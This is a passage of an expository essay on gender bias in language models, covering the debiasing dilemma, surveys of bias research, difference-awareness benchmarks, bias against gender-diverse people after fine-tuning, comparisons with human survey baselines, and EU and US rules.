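Written instructions against discrimination often failed in Karvonen and Marks's hiring tests, so a developer who keeps the associations and relies on such instructions needs strong evidence that the model follows them in the actual task.

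### The bias dilemma

Deery and Bailey explain the disagreement by distinguishing descriptive accuracy from normative correctness. A system is descriptively accurate if it reflects how things are, and normatively correct if it reflects how they ought to be. People expect a camera to be accurate. If it blurred anything immoral, it would hide a robber's face from the police. But people expect each other to behave well, and wouldn't excuse a sexist remark just because it accurately reflected how others talk.

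Deery and Bailey argue that debiasing an embedding and leaving it alone both have ethical drawbacks, which creates a dilemma. An embedding records how people use words, so debiasing it discards evidence that could help someone study or correct sexism. Leaving the sexism in risks spreading it, because a model's output can reach far more people than the original writers did. Those readers may then repeat the sexism in text that trains later models.

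They advise correcting a system's outputs for each task instead of correcting the underlying model. A speech recogniser must transcribe a sexist remark faithfully so that listeners can hold the speaker to account. A translator has only slightly more freedom. A captioning program can choose among many true descriptions of a photograph, so it can avoid demeaning ones. A chatbot has the most freedom, and should never endorse obedience when someone asks how obedient a wife should be.

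Deery and Bailey also discuss image searches for "CEO". In 2018, women led 5% of the 500 largest US companies, and Google had changed its results to show a higher proportion of women. The change might weaken a stereotype, but it could also hide a real disparity from people who want to reduce it. Deery and Bailey doubt that the dilemma strictly applies here, since the original results may not have been accurate.

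The dilemma arises only when accuracy itself causes the bias, and an embedding can be accurate about language but inaccurate about jobs. The language models that van der Linden and colleagues tested exaggerated the real gender gaps in occupations. If a model makes every nurse a woman, lowering the share to the real 87.3% makes it both more accurate and less stereotyped. Accuracy conflicts with reducing the stereotype only if the developer wants to lower the share further.

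Correcting outputs is also impossible for someone who releases an embedding or a model for others to build on. Deery and Bailey themselves note that such models end up in many applications their developers may never hear about.

### Saying who is harmed

In *Language (Technology) is Power*, Blodgett, Barocas and colleagues (2020) object that researchers often call something bias without saying whom it harms or how. They surveyed 146 papers on bias in language systems, 54 of them about embeddings. Of the 146 papers, 16% gave vague reasons for the work or none. Another 32% had no apparent ethical motive and often focused on how well a system performed.

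The survey distinguishes allocational harms, in which a system distributes things like jobs or credit unfairly, from representational harms, in which it demeans a group, stereotypes it or ignores it. Thirty papers gave allocational harms as a motive, but only four proposed a way to measure or reduce them. Papers on embeddings were especially likely to justify their work by effects on later systems that they never measured. Blodgett and colleagues quote the 2016 paper on hard debiasing as an example. They argue that stereotyping is harmful in its own right, so studying it doesn't need to be justified by hypothetical effects on hiring.

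Filling the nurse sentence with "she" could misdescribe a particular man, reinforce the stereotype that nursing is women's work, or, in a hiring program, help deny a man an interview. A developer worried about the interview should measure hiring decisions rather than rely on a 50% stereotype score. Someone worried about reinforcing the stereotype should examine the text that people will read.

Naming the harm doesn't settle what to do about it, though. A children's publisher and a labour statistician could agree on all the harms and still want different pronouns from a model. Talat and Blodgett (2025), in *Ethics and Bias in Natural Language Processing*, describe bias and fairness as "essentially contested concepts", with several definitions that sometimes conflict. Someone who publishes a general-purpose embedding can't list everyone it will affect, so they must choose a default. But if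 they state the harm, users can judge whether that default suits them.

### Difference awareness

Wang and colleagues argue that fairness sometimes requires treating groups differently. The US military draft, for example, applies to men but not women, and a false accusation of terrorism may do more harm to a Muslim than to an atheist. Yet 32 of the 37 benchmarks in their review counted any difference between groups as a fault. A system that ignored group membership would get perfect scores on those 32.

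The eight tests have 2,000 questions each. In half of the questions, the right answer distinguishes between two groups, and in the other half it treats them the same. Four tests are descriptive and cover religion, occupations, law and asylum. The other four are normative and cover subjects such as affirmative action and cultural appropriation.

For the questions where the groups differ, let A be the number of answers that pick the correct group, B the number that pick the other group, and C the number that pick neither. For the questions where the groups should be treated the same, let D and E be the numbers of answers that wrongly pick one group or the other. The two scores are

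difference awareness = A / (A + B + C)

contextual awareness = A / (A + D + E)

Suppose a model picks the correct group 600 times, the wrong group 100 times and neither 300 times. On the other 1,000 questions, it wrongly picks a group 300 times. Its difference awareness is 600 / 1,000, or 0.60, and its contextual awareness is 600 / (600 + 300), or 0.67. Random guessing would score about 0.33 on both measures. A model that always chose neither would score 0 on difference awareness.

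Wang and colleagues tested ten models in late 2024. On two established fairness benchmarks, a 9-billion-parameter version of Gemma 2 and GPT-4o were the fairest, with scores between 0.95 and 1. On the new measures, they rarely scored above 0.75. More capable models had better contextual awareness but no better difference awareness.

The researchers tried four debiasing prompts on three of the larger models, and difference awareness fell in nearly every case, most of all on the normative tests. One prompt stated that the law forbade considering any protected characteristic. Some models that had correctly answered that women were overrepresented in an occupation changed their answer to "neither" when the prompt asked them to be fair. The exception was the asylum test, possibly because the prompts made models more willing to grant asylum to one group instead of refusing both.

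Prompts that encouraged models to notice differences had the opposite effect, raising difference awareness but lowering contextual awareness, because the models also began to distinguish between groups when they shouldn't. A single instruction is unlikely to make models distinguish between groups only when they should.

These experiments used prompts, so they don't show whether projection or swapping words would also make a model contradict facts about nurses. There is some reason to test this, since Limisiewicz and colleagues' method weakened factual gender information along with stereotypes.

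The normative tests are easier to dispute than the descriptive ones. One question is who should avoid wearing a war bonnet to a costume party, and the expected answer is a white American, not a member of the Lakota tribe. A reader who rejects that view can reasonably reject the score too. The workforce result doesn't depend on such values, because a model that contradicts a published statistic is wrong. Wang and colleagues recommend choosing the tests that suit an application rather than averaging all eight.

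### People outside the pairs

Most of these targets compare "she" with "he" and leave out people who use neither pronoun. A model could fill the blank in the nurse sentence with "she" 49.5% of the time, "he" 49.5% and "they" 1%, and still meet the target for swapped text. Hall Maudslay and colleagues acknowledge that working with pairs of words "imposes a gender binary", and that research on reducing bias almost entirely omits non-binary people.

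If "they" is added as a third option, it is unclear what making all three pronouns equally likely would achieve, because "they" can refer to several people, to one person whose gender is unknown, or to a non-binary person. Linear erasure could in principle equalise the averages of three or more groups, but it would need labelled examples from each group.

Ordinary fine-tuning can also increase bias that tests covering only women and men don't detect. Ovalle, Lehman Pavasovic and colleagues (2025), in *The Root Shapes the Fruit*, looked at the public documentation of 15 leading chatbots and found that developers relied on a few bias benchmarks. They checked which groups five of these benchmarks covered. All five included women and men, but only two included anyone else.

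They then had models continue 90,000 prompts, such as "Alex is genderfluid and", with 100 names and 50 gender identities. A classifier labelled how favourably each continuation portrayed the person. The table shows how many percentage points more often continuations were negative for transgender, non-binary and other gender-diverse people than for people described with a binary gender.

| Model | Before fine-tuning | Preference training (DPO) only | Supervised fine-tuning only | Both |
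|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia, 2.8 billion parameters | 14.7 | 10.9 | 14.6 | 14.7 |
| Pythia, 6.9 billion | 11.3 | 8.0 | 12.5 | 15.5 |
| Llama, 7 billion | 7.0 | 6.8 | 10.2 | 13.6 |
| Llama, 13 billion | 3.9 | 9.5 | 12.3 | 13.1 |

Three of the four models had a larger gap after both kinds of training than before. The training was meant to make them helpful and harmless in general, not to remove gender bias. Some neutral descriptions had turned into stories of hardship, such as a person hiding their identity for fear of losing their job. Such a story can reflect real discrimination, so a negative label isn't always evidence of prejudice. But a model that turns most mentions of non-binary people into tragedies still gives a distorted picture of them. These are older models, and newer ones may behave differently.

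### Survey answers as a target

Choi, Ahn and colleagues (2026), in *Anchoring LLM Gender Bias to Human Baselines*, compare models' descriptions of job candidates with people's descriptions of themselves. In January 2026, they told six models that they had decided to hire a candidate, gave only the candidate's sex, and asked them to fill in a 100-question personality inventory for that person. They did this 400 times for each sex in each of four languages. The human baseline came from an earlier survey of 48 countries in which people answered the same questions about themselves.

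The table shows the results for emotionality, a trait that includes anxiety and sentimentality. Each number is the average rating for women minus the average for men, divided by the typical spread of the ratings, so zero means no difference.

| Language | People | Claude | GPT | Gemini | DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English (US baseline) | 0.98 | 1.49 | 1.76 | 0.81 | 0.18 |
| Korean | 0.41 | 2.04 | 0.93 | 0.64 | 0.26 |
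| Japanese | 0.47 | 1.72 | 1.47 | 0.69 | 0.52 |
| Chinese (Hong Kong baseline) | 0.65 | 1.52 | 1.35 | 0.80 | 0.11 |

In Korean, Claude's difference between women and men was five times the difference among Koreans. DeepSeek's difference in Chinese was close to zero. That would be nearly ideal if the target were equal treatment, but it is too low against the survey target.

An overall match can also hide errors. Syn-Pro, a model built for Japanese, scored 0.54 for emotionality in Japanese, close to the human figure of 0.47. But it exaggerated the gender difference in sentimentality and reversed the one in anxiety, rating men as slightly more anxious than women.

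A baseline like this is useful for detecting exaggeration, but it is a poor goal for decisions about individuals, because an average difference between women and men is weak evidence about one candidate. The survey also found larger sex differences in countries with more gender equality, so a model that had to match the baseline would, oddly, have to separate women and men more sharply in the United States than in Korea.

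Choi and colleagues stress that people describing themselves are not doing the same thing as a model describing a stranger. The result also depends on the spread of the ratings, because the average difference between women and men is divided by it. A difference of 0.3 points gives 0.5 when the spread is 0.6 but 2.0 when it is 0.15. Repeated answers from one model about the same imaginary candidate may well vary less than answers from thousands of people, which would make the model's stereotype look larger in comparison.

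### Targets in public rules

Governments have begun to set their own targets. The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires developers of high-risk systems, including recruitment software, to examine their data for biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination and to take appropriate steps to detect, prevent and reduce them. The data must also be sufficiently representative for the system's purpose. The Act doesn't prescribe a bias score or a proportion of women.

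These two duties could conflict for software that screens nurses. A representative set of past employees would be about 87% female in the United States and could have a similar imbalance in Europe, and a program trained on it might learn to prefer women. The developer would then have to correct for an imbalance that the data had recorded accurately. The duties were originally due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them for uses such as recruitment, until December 2027 at the latest.

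A US executive order of July 2025, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, applies only to language models that federal agencies buy. It calls for truthful answers to factual questions and for ideological neutrality, and it criticises systems that change the race or sex of historical figures to make images more diverse. In December 2025, the Office of Management and Budget told agencies to put these principles into their contracts and gave them until March 2026 to update their purchasing procedures.

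The order requires truthfulness, which clearly favours the real figure on the workforce question. It gives less guidance on stories. A developer who makes half of all fictional nurses men could call this neutral treatment of the sexes, while a critic could call it manipulating how often each sex appears.
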